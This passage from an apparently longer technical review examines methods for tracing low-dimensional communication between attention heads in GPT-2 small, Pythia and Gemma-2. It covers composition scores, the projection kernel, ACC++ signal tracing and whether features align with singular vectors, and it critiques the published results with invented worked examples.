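The experiments so far began with heads already thought to be involved. Wang's map covers every pair of heads in which one is in an earlier layer than the other. GPT-2 small has 9,504 such pairs, and each has three whole-matrix scores, one each for queries, keys and values, making 28,512 in total.

To judge each score, Wang asks what it would be if one head's subspace were turned at random while all the singular values stayed the same. The average is $1/d$, as above, and the variance also has an exact formula:

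$$\text{Var}(C^2) = \frac{2}{(d-1)(d+2)} \left( \sum_k p_k^2 - \frac{1}{d} \right) \left( \sum_\ell q_\ell^2 - \frac{1}{d} \right)$$

Each pair's z-score is the number of standard deviations by which $C^2$ differs from $1/d$. The table gives the share of pairs at least two standard deviations above or below chance in the smallest GPT-2 model and the largest Pythia model in the census.

| Composition | GPT-2 small, above | GPT-2 small, below | Pythia-6.9B, above | Pythia-6.9B, below |
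|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 61% | 27% | 50% | 10% |
| Key | 55% | 34% | 84% | 4% |
| Value | 25% | 65% | 31% | 50% |

In each of the seven models, between 70 and 89% of head pairs score far above or far below chance, averaged over the three kinds of composition. Pairs below chance have subspaces closer to perpendicular than random ones would be. About 47% of GPT-2 small's scores are above chance. In a randomly initialised copy of the model, only about 2% are above and 2% below, which confirms that the baseline is right and that training produces the excess in the trained model.

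The alignment appears early in training. After 1,000 of Pythia-160m's 143,000 steps, 61% of key-composition scores and 73% of query-composition scores were already above chance, and almost none were below. Other pairs separated mostly after step 1,000.

A score above chance is weak evidence that two heads work together, since nearly half of all scores in GPT-2 small are above chance. Raising the threshold by a few standard deviations wouldn't help much, because the median z-score among that model's above-chance query-composition pairs is 18.

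A large z-score can also go with a small effect. Wang illustrates his method with heads 4.7 and 8.10, whose z-score is 15.7. If their subspaces were perpendicular, $C^2$ would be 0 and the z-score would be −36, so one standard deviation is 1/36 of the chance value. $C^2$ for the actual pair is therefore only $15.7/36$, or 44%, above chance. The score $C$ itself is 0.043, against 0.036 by chance. The standard deviation is small because a score for whole heads averages over thousands of pairs of directions.

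A single component's score is not averaged over the upstream head's components, so it varies more by chance. If both heads have 64 equal singular values, the formula gives a chance spread about eight times as wide for one component as for the whole head. We should therefore expect some scatter among a head's 64 component scores. This is why it makes more sense to compare a component with the others in its head, as Merullo and colleagues did, than with zero or $1/d$.

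To decide which connections to draw on his map, Wang compares each pair with other trained pairs that have the same kind of composition and are the same number of layers apart, rather than with the random baseline. He sets the threshold so that at most 5% of the selected connections are expected to be false, which leaves 1,051 of the 28,512. He measures the typical score and spread with medians, because ordinary averages and standard deviations let the strongest pairs inflate the spread by as much as five times. Using averages and standard deviations would remove 61% of the selected connections.

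Head 4.11 ranks first in whole-matrix key scores as a source for every induction head in GPT-2 small, but Merullo and colleagues found no single component that stood out in the connection from 4.11 to head 5.5. Whole-matrix scores can therefore identify an important connection even where splitting the upstream matrix doesn't isolate a candidate direction. A connection spread over several components would produce this result, which is a reason to run both calculations.

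### Leaving out the singular values

Yamagiwa and colleagues take the opposite approach to splitting. They argue that the composition score puts too much emphasis on the few directions with large singular values, and replace it with the projection kernel, which measures only how far two subspaces overlap. If the columns of $U$ and $V$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the subspace that the upstream head writes to and the one that the downstream head reads from, then

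$$\text{PK} = \lVert V^\top U \rVert_F^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{64} \cos^2 \theta_i$$

The angles $\theta_i$ are the principal angles. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other, the second is the smallest such angle when both directions must be perpendicular to the first pair, and so on. PK runs from 0 for perpendicular subspaces to 64 for identical ones. When the subspaces share some directions exactly and are otherwise perpendicular, PK equals the number of shared directions. Two random 64-dimensional subspaces of GPT-2 small's residual stream have an average PK of $64^2/768$, or about 5.3.

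If every $p_k$ and $q_\ell$ is set to 1/64, the composition score, after squaring and rescaling, becomes PK. Three invented connections show how the two differ. The first two use the earlier example, with the upstream head putting 0.1 of its squared weight on the shared direction in the first and 0.001 in the second. In the third, the two heads share all 64 directions and have equal singular values.

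| Connection | Whole-matrix score | Best component's score | PK |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared direction, upstream share 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.89 | 1 |
| One shared direction, upstream share 0.001 | 0.028 | 0.89 | 1 |
| All 64 directions shared equally | 0.125 | 0.125 | 64 |
| Chance | 0.036 | 0.036 | 5.3 |

The broad connection has a much higher PK score than the two one-direction connections, which both score below chance. PK is therefore a poor tool for finding the kind of connection Merullo and colleagues describe, unless the heads also overlap in other directions.

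On real heads, PK and the composition score rank pairs similarly overall but disagree about the highest-ranked ones. Over all 9,504 pairs in GPT-2 small, their rank correlations are between 0.84 and 0.89. Among pairs in the top 3% of either list, the correlations drop to between −0.25 and 0.19. A researcher who follows up the strongest candidates would therefore study largely different heads depending on the measure.

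Yamagiwa and colleagues tested whether PK or the composition score is better at finding known heads. They labelled 36 of the 144 heads by their role in the IOI task, ranked all pairs by each score, and used the area under the precision–recall curve to measure how well the top of each ranking picks out labelled heads. A perfect ranking would score 1 and a random one roughly 0.25, because a quarter of the heads have labels. For query composition, PK reached 0.446 and the composition score 0.227. For keys, they reached 0.451 and 0.352, and for values, 0.289 and 0.215. PK also had the higher average in BLOOM-560M and Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct. The query result fits Merullo and colleagues' finding that scores for whole matrices, before splitting, did no better than chance at picking out known interactions.

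A ranking can score well on this test by containing the right heads, even if it connects them incorrectly. PK ranks some known connections highly, such as the one from inhibition head 8.10 to mover head 9.6, but others from the 2022 circuit are missing from its top 30 for each kind of composition. It also gives high values to head 4.7 paired with many later heads. Head 4.7 attends largely to its own position and passes on what is already there, so its large overlaps may reflect a general-purpose role more than a specific connection to any one of them.

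Wang objects to discarding the singular values, because they determine how strongly a head responds along each direction. PK for query composition uses only the downstream head's query weights. If the key weights hardly respond to the matching direction on the key side, a signal along the query direction barely changes attention, but PK still gives it full weight. The composition score uses the product of query and key weights, so it gives that signal almost no weight. Wang's argument seems strong when the aim is to predict an effect on attention, but PK's better results on the IOI heads suggest that broad overlap is a useful clue to which heads belong to the same circuit.

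Yamagiwa and colleagues also examined how concentrated the top scores are. For the five highest-scoring pairs of each kind, they split the squared composition score into its 4,096 terms, one for each combination of an upstream and a downstream direction. In most of these pairs, the first 10 to 100 terms make up most of the total. The terms of PK fall off more gradually in its own top pairs. These results are weak support for low-dimensional signalling because the pairs came from the top of a ranking that only heads with concentrated weights can reach.

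## Finding the directions a head uses on a given prompt

A head's weights show which directions it could respond to, but on any one prompt many of those directions carry no signal. We therefore run the model once on the prompt and record the vectors that the head reads. From these vectors and the head's QK matrix, we can calculate how much each singular component of the matrix adds to an attention score, and then look for the upstream heads that wrote along the components with large contributions.

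Gabriel Franco and Mark Crovella of Boston University, with several colleagues, published versions of this method in 2024, 2025 and 2026. The number of directions they report fell over those years from a handful or more per head to one for most connections, partly because they changed what they count.

### Splitting the attention score

The attention score (leaving out the factor $\sqrt{64}$) is a sum of 64 terms, one for each singular component of the QK matrix:

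$$x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j = \sum_{k=0}^{63} s_k \,(x_i^\top u_k)(v_k^\top x_j)$$

The singular values come from the weights, and the two factors in brackets come from a single run of the model, without a second prompt or an ablation.

Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, found that the largest terms in Pythia-160m often come from components with some of the smallest singular values.

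### Separating signal from noise

Franco and Crovella hypothesized in 2024 that when a head detects a specific feature, only a few of the 64 terms will be large. One reason to expect this is that training may align a head's singular vectors with the features it detects. They objected to choosing components by hand, as Merullo and colleagues had done, because the relevant components change with the input. They wanted a rule that picks components automatically for each pair of tokens.

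Their rule defines "noise" as the largest set of terms whose sum is zero or less, and keeps the rest. To find this set, one sorts the terms and adds them up from the most negative, stopping when the next term would make the sum positive. The remaining terms are the largest positive ones, and their sum is at least the full score.

Suppose a head had only eight terms: 10, 6, 3, 1, 0.5, −0.5, −1 and −3. The score is 16. The six smallest terms add up to zero, so the rule keeps two components, with contributions of 10 and 6. If the −3 were −9 instead, the score would be 10 and the seven smallest terms would add up to zero, so the rule would keep only the component that contributes 10. The component that contributes 6 would then count as noise, even though its contribution is the same.

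Strong opposing terms can therefore make a head look lower-dimensional than it is. Franco and Crovella acknowledge that their tracing ignores negative terms, which they think help determine when a head does not attend to a token. They also call the rule "perhaps too permissive", meaning that it may keep too many components, but the example shows that it can also keep too few.

They applied the rule to 256 IOI prompts of 14 to 20 tokens. They considered only cases in which one token received more than half of a head's attention, and excluded attention to the first token, which tends to receive a head's attention when there is nothing useful to move. The rule usually kept 20 or fewer of the 64 components, and often only two or three.

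The rule gives fairly low counts even when the terms have no structure. Suppose the 64 terms were random draws from a bell curve centred on zero. If their sum were one standard deviation above zero, the four or five largest terms would be enough to reach it. At three standard deviations, it would take about 15. A count below 20 is therefore weak evidence that a head uses few directions.

Franco and Crovella also ran the model on the first 21 tokens of 256 texts from The Pile, a large collection of general text, and again found counts far below 64. This suggests that the IOI templates don't cause the low counts, but the rule could still cause them, since this check used the same one.

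*Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* provides a better check, using a measure that is unaffected by terms cancelling. The measure is the participation ratio of the terms' absolute sizes divided by the number of terms, so it equals 1 if all terms have the same size and 1/64 if only one is nonzero. In Pythia-160m, its average over the heads in the IOI circuit fell during training, which means the contributions became more concentrated. The decline disappeared when Franco and colleagues randomly rotated the singular vectors but kept the singular values, so the concentration depends on the particular directions and does not follow from the matrix's rank or singular values. The concentration was stronger in some heads than in others.

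### How many components each head uses

Franco and Crovella found that in GPT-2 small, many of the components kept on one prompt are also kept on others, which would not happen if they were random. They also found that the number of these recurring components depends on the head's role.

| Head | Role | Components that recur when it attends |
|---|---|---|
| 4.11 | Previous-token | Mainly one |
| 8.6 | Inhibition | About six |
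| 9.9 | Mover | A larger set, with 12 used at least 100 times |
| 3.0 | Duplicate-token | A broad set |

When one of these heads is not attending to a token, a small but completely different set of components again accounts for most of the score. Counting directions only when the head attends therefore misses those that reduce its attention.

Head 3.0 probably uses a broad set of directions because it detects whether two tokens are the same word. This requires comparing them along many directions, since a match along one shows only that the tokens share one property. Low-dimensional reading therefore does not hold for all attention heads, even within this circuit.

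These counts describe what a head reads to determine where it attends, not what it writes. Head 4.11 reads mainly one component, but Merullo and colleagues found that no single component stood out in what it writes for head 5.5. Head 8.6 reads about six components to locate the repeated name, but one component of its output stands out in the connection to head 9.9.

The result for head 4.11 also needs careful interpretation, because one component cannot make a head attend to the previous token at every position. The component adds to the attention score the product of one number for the attending token and one for the attended token. If the first number has the same sign at two positions, the component ranks the tokens available to both in the same order. But a previous-token head should score token 1 above token 2 when attending from token 2, and token 2 above token 1 when attending from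 token 3. Unless the sign flips between these positions, other components must contribute to at least one of these choices. "Mainly one" component can therefore account for the size of the score even when others help determine which token the head attends to.

A similar problem affects head 9.9. Franco and Crovella used the 12 recurring components to measure how much of each token's vector lies in the subspace that 9.9 reads at the attended token, and this measure cleanly separated names from other words. But "Mary" and "John" are both names, so this signal raises both scores and explains little of the head's preference for "Mary". Some of the 12 components may only distinguish names from other words, in which case fewer than 12 would carry the preference that the inhibition heads control.

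### From directions to upstream heads

After choosing the components, one can calculate how much each upstream head contributes to them. Let $o_i$ be what an upstream head wrote at the attending token, and $K$ the set of components that the rule kept. Its contribution through the query is

$$c = \sum_{k \in K} \sqrt{s_k}\; u_k^\top o_i$$

and the contribution through the key uses $v_k$ and the attended token instead. The square root divides each singular value equally between the two sides.

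Without filtering, when all 64 components are included, many upstream heads seem to contribute strongly to head 9.9's query at the final "to", and the known inhibition heads do not stand out. With only the kept components, head 8.6 stands out, and heads 7.3 and 7.9 also become visible. This supports the choice of components, because Franco and Crovella made it without using the 2022 circuit.

They then repeated the calculation backwards from heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0. At each step, they kept the smallest set of upstream heads that supplied at least 70% of the total contribution, and continued from the heads in that set that attended mostly to one token. The connections that appeared more than 170 times over the 256 prompts linked 21 heads. These included 11 of the 16 heads from the 2022 circuit that a trace starting at the movers could reach. The other ten might be mistakes, or heads that the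 earlier patching experiments missed. Head 2.8, which attends to the verb, seems to be one of the missed heads, because removing its signals affects the model's answer.

### Removing a signal from one reader or from all

Franco and Crovella tested whether the model uses a traced signal by removing it in two ways. A local intervention subtracts the upstream head's signal only from the input to the chosen downstream head. A global intervention subtracts it from the upstream head's output, so every later component receives the altered stream. They also "boosted" signals by adding them a second time.

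Removing a signal lowered the logit difference for almost all the connections tested, and boosting a signal raised it. Connections with larger calculated contributions generally had larger effects. The cosine similarity between the residual stream vector before and after a local change was usually above 0.999, and the vector's length typically changed by less than 1%. Edits this small are unlikely to have lowered performance simply by damaging the vector.

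As a control, Franco and Crovella repeated the interventions with an equal number of components drawn at random from those the rule had discarded. These had much less effect. The smaller effect on attention was almost guaranteed, because the discarded components together add nothing to the score. The smaller effect on the model's answer is more informative, because the rule doesn't use the answer to choose components. The experiment shows that the chosen directions matter, but it doesn't give their removal share, because it doesn't compare the signal with the upstream head's whole output.

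Head 9.6 was an exception. Removing its incoming signals locally reduced its attention score as expected, but the logit difference rose, and it rose more when the attention fell further. Removing them globally lowered the logit difference. The signals controlled where 9.6 attended, so the unexpected result concerns what 9.6 contributes to the answer. Franco and Crovella suggest that it has a different role from the other movers.

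The gap between local and global effects also shows that connections share signals. Franco and Crovella removed all the traced signals leaving heads 0.9 and 0.11. Removing them globally reduced performance substantially, and removing both heads' signals did more damage than removing those of either head alone. Removing them locally had a smaller effect, which suggests that other routes compensated for the loss.

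### Asking what would stop the attention

The 2024 rule splits the raw score, although attention depends only on differences between scores. Franco and Crovella (2025) corrected this in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*. They use the term attention-causal communication (ACC) for signals that cause a head to attend to a particular token. They look for the smallest set of upstream components and the smallest subspace such that the head would not have attended to the token if those components had not written into that subspace.

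An exact search would be difficult, because there are infinitely many subspaces and the softmax is nonlinear. They limit the subspaces to those spanned by the head's singular vectors, and replace the softmax with a linear quantity called relative attention. If the attending token $i$ has $n$ tokens to choose from, then its relative attention to token $j$ is

$$r_{ij} = \text{score}_{ij} - \frac{1}{n-1} \sum_{m \neq j} \text{score}_{im}$$

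This is the token's score minus the average score of the other tokens. Subtracting that average cancels any component that raises every score equally, including signals that all candidate tokens share.

Relative attention $r_{ij}$ is also positive for any token that receives more than $1/n$ of the attention. Such a token's exponentiated score is above the average exponentiated score, which is at least the exponential of the average score, so the token's own score is above average. An intervention that brings $r_{ij}$ down to zero therefore leaves the token with at most $1/n$ of the attention.

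In *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, a poster on the same work, Franco and Crovella describe a two-step search. They first find the smallest set of singular components whose terms add up to $r_{ij}$. Then they divide $r_{ij}$ among the upstream components that wrote into the subspace spanned by that set, and find the fewest of these whose shares also add up to $r_{ij}$.

*Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* counts components the same way and reports that heads in Pythia-160m's IOI circuit typically need between one and four. In GPT-2 small, the number varies with the head's role but is mostly low. The count still stops once the largest terms add up to the total, so opposing terms can lower it, as they could in 2024.

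The 2025 method also revealed "control signals", which make heads attend to the first token. A single direction can thus be important to a head because it switches the head's normal behaviour on or off. Some of these directions are nearly identical across several heads, so deleting one globally could change many heads at once.

### Pairs of components and directions

*Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Tassis and colleagues, 2026) argues that the linear stand-in selects more than it needs to, because a head effectively stops attending to a token well before relative attention reaches zero. Their version, ACC++, uses the actual attention weight.

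ACC++ first pairs every upstream component with every singular direction. Head 9.9 has 108 heads, nine MLPs and the input embedding before it, so with 64 directions there are about 7,500 pairs. Each pair represents what one component wrote along one direction. ACC++ searches separately for signals at the attending token and signals at the attended tokens. In the second search, removing a pair deletes what the component wrote along that direction at every token the head could attend to, because the softmax makes each token's attention weight depend on the scores of all of them.

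To rank the pairs, ACC++ uses integrated gradients, a way of dividing a nonlinear function's output among its inputs. The method multiplies all the scores by a number $t$ that rises from 0 to 1, and tracks how each pair affects the attention along the way. Let $C_{qm}$ be the amount that pair $q$ adds to the score of token $m$, and $p_m(t)$ the attention to token $m$ at stage $t$. For attention to token $j$, the pair gets the credit

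$$\text{credit}_q = \int_0^1 p_j(t)\left(C_{qj} - \sum_m p_m(t)\, C_{qm}\right) dt$$

The bracket compares what the pair adds to the chosen token with the attention-weighted average of what it adds to all tokens. A pair that adds the same amount to every token gets no credit. At $t = 0$ the head attends equally to all $n$ tokens, so the credits of all the pairs add up to the final attention weight minus $1/n$.

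ACC++ then removes pairs in order of credit, recomputing the attention after each removal, until the attention falls below a threshold. It reports the removed pairs as the signals. The credits stay fixed during the search, although removing one pair can change how much the others matter. The reported set is therefore small but may not be the smallest whose removal brings the attention below the threshold.

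The threshold for the IOI experiments is $2.5/n$, or two and a half times an even share of attention. Franco and colleagues chose it by plotting attention weights multiplied by $n$. The curve bends between 1.5 and 2.5, where the mass of roughly even weights gives way to a long tail of concentrated ones. Any value in that range would fit their reasoning, and they used the highest, which gives the smallest graphs.

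They repeated the 2025 experiments in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160m and Gemma-2 2B on IOI and two other tasks. In every model and task, most signals used one direction. The new graphs had fewer nodes and edges on average than the older ones, but agreed with published circuits about as well. Removing the signals still changed IOI performance far more than removing random ones did. Evidently, many of the connections in the older graphs weren't needed to match published circuits or to find signals that affect IOI performance.

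### Biases and rotary embeddings

The three models being compared use different attention formulas, which ACC++ has to handle. GPT-2 adds constant offsets to its queries and keys. For each offset, ACC++ finds a fixed vector in the stream that would produce it. If $b_Q$ is the query offset and $W_Q^\dagger$ is the pseudoinverse of $W_Q$, a matrix for which $W_Q^\dagger W_Q$ is the identity, then adding $b_Q^\top W_Q^\dagger$ to the stream vector $x_i^\top$ gives exactly the right query. Keys work the same way. This replaces the earlier method of appending a 1 to each stream vector, so the QK matrix keeps its original size and the offset becomes one more input.

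Pythia and Gemma use rotary position embeddings, which rotate each query and key by angles that depend on the token's position. The score then depends on the distance between the tokens:

$$\text{score}_{ij} \propto x_i^\top W_Q\, \mathcal{R}^{(i-j)}\, W_K^\top x_j$$

The matrix between the two stream vectors differs at each distance, so the head no longer has a single list of singular components. Merullo and colleagues had this difficulty with query and key composition in Pythia. The 2025 method used a separate matrix for each distance.

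ACC++ moves the rotation to the inputs by replacing $x_i^\top$ with $x_i^\top M_i$, where $M_i = W_Q \mathcal{R}^i W_Q^\dagger$, and making a matching change to $x_j$. Because $M_i W_Q = W_Q \mathcal{R}^i$, the query is rotated correctly while the matrix in the middle remains $W_Q W_K^\top$. Each head therefore needs only one decomposition. The calculation would be unreliable if $W_Q$ or $W_K$ were nearly rank-deficient, but Franco and colleagues checked the matrices in all three models and found no such problem.

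This changes what "one direction" means in these models. Component $k$ responds to the amount of $u_k$ in the rotated input, which is the amount of $M_i u_k$ in the residual stream, and $M_i u_k$ changes with the position $i$. To send the same signal at token 5 and token 50, an upstream head may have to write along different directions, though the difference is small where the rotation is slow. A count of one in Pythia or Gemma therefore means one direction at each position, not necessarily the same direction across the whole text. GPT-2 does not have this complication because it adds position information to the residual stream at the start.

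### What a count of one leaves out

An invented example shows how much the reported number depends on the method. A head can attend to 16 tokens and scores one of them 6.0 higher than the other 15, which have equal scores. That token therefore gets 96% of the attention. Three upstream heads, P, Q and R, produce the gap in scores by writing along two directions at the attending token.

| Upstream head | Direction | Adds to the score gap |
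|---|---|---|
| P | $u_a$ | 3.0 |
| Q | $u_b$ | 2.0 |
| P | $u_b$ | 0.9 |
| R | $u_a$ | 0.1 |

ACC++ stops when the attention is below $2.5/16$, or 15.6%. Removing P's signal along $u_a$ leaves a gap of 3.0 and attention of 57%. Also removing Q's signal along $u_b$ leaves a gap of 1.0 and attention of 15.3%, so the search ends. ACC++ reports two connections, each with one direction.

The 2025 method has to account for the whole gap. Neither direction supplies 6.0 alone, so the method needs both, along with all three upstream heads. The result is three connections that share a two-dimensional subspace. The head and the prompt are the same, and part of the apparent drop from two directions to one comes from assigning directions to individual connections instead of to the head's whole attention decision.

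A head can therefore use many directions even if each of its connections uses only one. The invented head reads two, and a head with ten upstream partners could read ten. One would have to count the distinct directions across all of a head's connections to find out how many it uses.

The stopping rule also leaves out part of P's own signal. P contributes 0.9 along $u_b$, 23% of its total effect on the gap, but the search ends before reaching that direction. With a threshold of $1.5/16$, which is also within the range that Franco and colleagues consider reasonable, the search would continue and P's connection would have two directions.

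Weaker attention makes the problem worse. With 16 tokens and the same threshold, ACC++ must remove 83% of a gap of 6.0, but only 66% of a gap of 3.0 and 49% of a gap of 2.0. At a gap of 2.0, where the head gives the chosen token a third of its attention, removing a single pair that supplies half the gap ends the search, however many directions supply the other half. Stopping early is reasonable for finding a minimal cause, which was Franco and colleagues' aim. But the number of directions in a minimal cause is only a lower bound on the number that contribute, and it doesn't measure the removal share or the retained share of the direction found.

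ACC++ also covers only where a head attends. A signal can instead change what the downstream head copies, as in the value connection from head 3.0 to head 7.9. Such a signal does not enter head 7.9's attention score, so ACC++ leaves it out of the count for that connection.

The direction can also change from prompt to prompt. Franco and colleagues grouped their circuits from 3,000 IOI prompts. The groups were most distinct when they compared both the connections and the singular directions used, and less distinct when they compared only heads or only connections. The same directions recur across similar prompts, which is good evidence that they are not arbitrary. In GPT-2 small, the order of the names separates the groups. In Pythia-160m, the order matters little, and the groups mostly follow the wording around the names. Neither explains the groups well in Gemma-2 2B.

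Some heads in GPT-2 small, such as 5.9, read almost the same signals in both name orders. In other cases, a similar signal reaches a different head in each order, such as 4.7 in one and 3.2 in the other. A direction found on prompts with one order could therefore account for most of a connection on those prompts but have little effect when the names are reversed.

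## Whether singular vectors are the right axes

The counts of one to four directions per head, and of one per connection, use the singular vectors of the QK matrix as axes. The same attention score can have a different number of terms when it is written in other axes. A count of one is therefore informative about the model only if the model's features lie along the singular vectors. A feature is a property of the text, such as "this token is a name", that the model represents as a direction in the residual stream.

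### How the axes change the count

Suppose a head's QK matrix has only two components, with singular values 4 and 2. The attending token contains one feature, along $f = (u_0 + u_1)/\sqrt{2}$, and the attended token contains one, along $g = (v_0 + v_1)/\sqrt{2}$. Each feature lies at 45 degrees between two singular vectors. The score is

$$f^\top W_{QK}\, g = 4 \cdot \tfrac{1}{2} + 2 \cdot \tfrac{1}{2} = 2 + 1 = 3$$

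The head detects one pair of features, but the singular vectors split the score into two components. The larger component accounts for two thirds of the score, although the single direction $f$ carries the whole signal.

We could use $f$ and $g$ as axes instead, together with the perpendicular directions $f' = (u_0 - u_1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $g' = (v_0 - v_1)/\sqrt{2}$. The head then gives these scores:

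| | $g$ | $g'$ |
|---|---|---|
| $f$ | 3 | 1 |
| $f'$ | 1 | 3 |

The new axes give the right count for this token pair, but they have cross terms, since $f$ adds to the score when it is paired with $g'$. Singular vectors have no cross terms, because each $u_k$ interacts only with its own $v_k$. This simplifies the arithmetic, but it doesn't mean the model stores its features along them.

If both singular values were 3, the cross terms would vanish in the new axes too, and nothing in the matrix would favour one set over the other. Nearly equal values cause almost as much trouble:

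$$\begin{pmatrix} 3.01 & 0 \\ 0 & 2.99 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0.01 \\ 0.01 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both matrices have singular values 3.01 and 2.99, and no entry differs by more than 0.01, but the singular vectors of the second lie at 45 degrees to those of the first. For a feature pair along the first axis, one component of the first matrix contributes the whole score of 3.01, while two components of the second contribute 1.505 and 1.495. A tiny change in the weights therefore increases the number of contributing components from one to two.

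Under Wedin's theorem, the sine of the angle through which a singular vector turns is at most the size of the change in the matrix divided by the gap between the singular values. The change and the gap are both 0.02 here, so the limit is 1, which any angle satisfies. The plane that the two vectors span is much more stable, provided the other singular values are well separated from these two. Treating components with similar singular values as a group is therefore safer than counting them individually.

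### A reason for features to align

In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco and colleagues trained a small model in which they could see both the features and the singular vectors. It starts as an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. Each token has a random subset of 20 features, each with a random strength. The model represents the token in only 10 dimensions, as the sum of its features' vectors, and learns vectors that let it recover the strengths. Without an attention head, the 20 vectors settle into ten pairs pointing in opposite directions, spread evenly over the space.

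Franco and colleagues then added a head and trained it together with the autoencoder. The head had to attend when one chosen feature was present in the attending token and another in the attended token. After training, its QK matrix had a single large singular value, and the two chosen features lay along the corresponding singular vectors. These two features had also become perpendicular to all the others.

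The result held in a larger model with 100 features in 50 dimensions and 20 pairs to detect. All 40 features in those pairs lined up with singular vectors. Singular vectors on each side are perpendicular to each other, so the features that line up with them must be nearly perpendicular too. Training seems to produce this arrangement step by step. In a run with four pairs, the pair with the highest target score aligned first, and the next feature then became perpendicular to it. Overlapping features are harder to reconstruct, so training the autoencoder favours separating them.

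The set-up made the features easier to recover by giving the 20 pairs different target scores, from 26 down to 7. Two perpendicular pairs with the same target would give two equal singular values, and the decomposition could not recover the individual features. Alignment also failed when each feature appeared in less than about 4% of tokens, because training then included too few examples of each pair. Many features of real text are probably rarer than that, though language models also train for far longer.

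A head may also need to detect more pairs than it has dimensions. Franco and colleagues gave a head with five dimensions up to ten pairs. The pairs with the highest targets each kept their own singular vector, while those with the lowest targets all shared the last one. A single component can therefore carry several features, so counting it as one feature can be an underestimate.

### What the theorem proves

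Franco and colleagues also prove a result for a head that has to detect one pair, $x_1$ and $y_1$, among fixed features. Let the columns of $X$ be the features that an attending token can contain, and the columns of $Y$ those that an attended token can contain. Ideally, the head would give a score of 1 when $x_1$ meets $y_1$ and 0 for every other pair. With more features than dimensions, usually no matrix can do this exactly. The closest fit in the least-squares sense is proportional to

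$$\left(\Sigma_X^{-1} x_1\right)\left(\Sigma_Y^{-1} y_1\right)^\top, \qquad \Sigma_X = XX^\top, \quad \Sigma_Y = YY^\top$$

This matrix has rank one. Franco and colleagues use it to define the attention that the head should learn, and prove that training has a unique optimum at that matrix, so the rank of one is largely built into the target. The form of the singular vectors is more useful. Each is a feature multiplied by the inverse of a covariance matrix that describes how the features are spread over the space.

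Two features in two dimensions show the effect. Let $x_1 = (1, 0)$ and $x_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$. Then

$$\Sigma_X = \begin{pmatrix} 1.36 & 0.48 \\ 0.48 & 0.64 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma_X^{-1} x_1 = (1, -0.75)$$

The resulting direction is perpendicular to $x_2$, so the head can detect $x_1$ without responding to $x_2$. But this direction is 37 degrees away from $x_1$, so the singular vector that detects the feature is not the feature's own direction.

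This matters when a researcher deletes a signal from an upstream head's output. If that head wrote $x_1$, removing the part along the singular vector leaves $(0.36, 0.48)$, which is $0.6\,x_2$. The downstream head no longer responds, but every other component that reads the stream receives some $x_2$ that the upstream head never wrote.

The singular vectors match the features exactly only when the features are spread evenly, so that $\Sigma_X$ and $\Sigma_Y$ are multiples of the identity. Franco and colleagues estimated GPT-2 small's features with sparse autoencoders, which learn a large dictionary of directions from activations. Depending on the layer, the most crowded direction had 11 to 56 times the share it would have in an even spread. Their theorem on approximate alignment gives a useful guarantee only up to about 1.1 times the even share.

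They therefore tested uneven features by experiment. They froze the small model's 20 features, stretched them along a random direction to cover GPT-2's range, and trained only the head. The average cosine similarity between a feature and its closest singular vector stayed above 0.75. They describe this as good alignment.

That seems generous, because a cosine of 0.75 is an angle of 41 degrees, close to the 45 degrees of the worked case. The measure is also the best match among ten singular vectors, and even a random direction in ten dimensions would typically score about 0.6. Multiplying the singular vectors by $\Sigma_X$, which reverses the distortion, improved the match considerably. To do the same in a language model, one would first have to estimate how its features are spread.

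### The test in GPT-2 and Pythia

Nobody can directly check whether a language model's features align with singular vectors, because its true features are unknown. Franco and colleagues instead tested a consequence of alignment. If features align with singular vectors and a token pair contains few relevant features, only a few components should account for the attention. The low component counts in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160m fit this prediction, as does the result of the random-rotation test, although the Pythia results come from a single IOI prompt.

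The rotation shows that singular vectors are better axes than random ones, but not that they are better than axes chosen for a reason, such as directions learned from activations. The singular vectors may also be imperfectly aligned with the features the head detects. If a head needs four components, it may be detecting four features, each aligned with one singular vector, or a single feature that lies across all four.

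### Several computations in one head

Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, found signs that individual singular components do different jobs. They split GPT-2 small's MLP matrices and every head's QK and OV matrices into singular components, and gave each component a mask between 0 and 1. They trained the masks to keep the model's predictions close to the original while switching off as many components as possible. They replaced the value of each switched-off OV or MLP component with its value from a prompt with a different answer, and removed switched-off QK components.

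They used three tasks: IOI, completing the second year in "The treaty lasted from the year 1314 to the year 13" so that it is later than the first, and choosing "he" or "she" for a named person.

| Task | Components kept | Exact match | Accuracy with masks | Accuracy of the full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 8.7% | 77% | 70% | 79% |
| Later year | 4.8% | 33% | not reported | not reported |
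| Pronoun | 3.2% | 86% | 75% | 77% |

The pronoun result is good, but accuracy on IOI falls by nine percentage points. The year task has a low exact-match score, though exact match is a harsh measure when many years are correct. The selected components did much better than the same number chosen by singular value or at random. Like the rotation test, this comparison stays within one set of axes or uses arbitrary choices, so it can't show that singular vectors are the best axes.

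Three components of head 9.6's QK matrix respond to different things. The strongest gives a high score to the first token of the text. The seventh gives names an average score of +3.52 and words for actions an average of −4.44. The twenty-eighth gives higher scores to names, especially at their first mention. In head 9.9, the sixteenth component scores the second mention of a name 2.31 lower than the first. This looks like inhibition, but the inhibition score compares two different names, so it is unclear how much this component contributes to that score.

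The results are less clear for the year task, where five of the components kept in head 9.1 each favour the same token, the last two digits of the starting year, in 73 to 100% of prompts. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi interpret this as several components encoding the same information redundantly. A single feature lying between the five singular vectors would also produce this result. Head 6.9 is more concentrated, with one component that favours that token in every prompt and has an average score more than twice that of any other component listed.

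The masks can't distinguish these explanations because they only scale fixed singular vectors. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi list this as a limitation and suggest letting the vectors change slightly. Researchers who learn directions by optimisation drop the restriction entirely.

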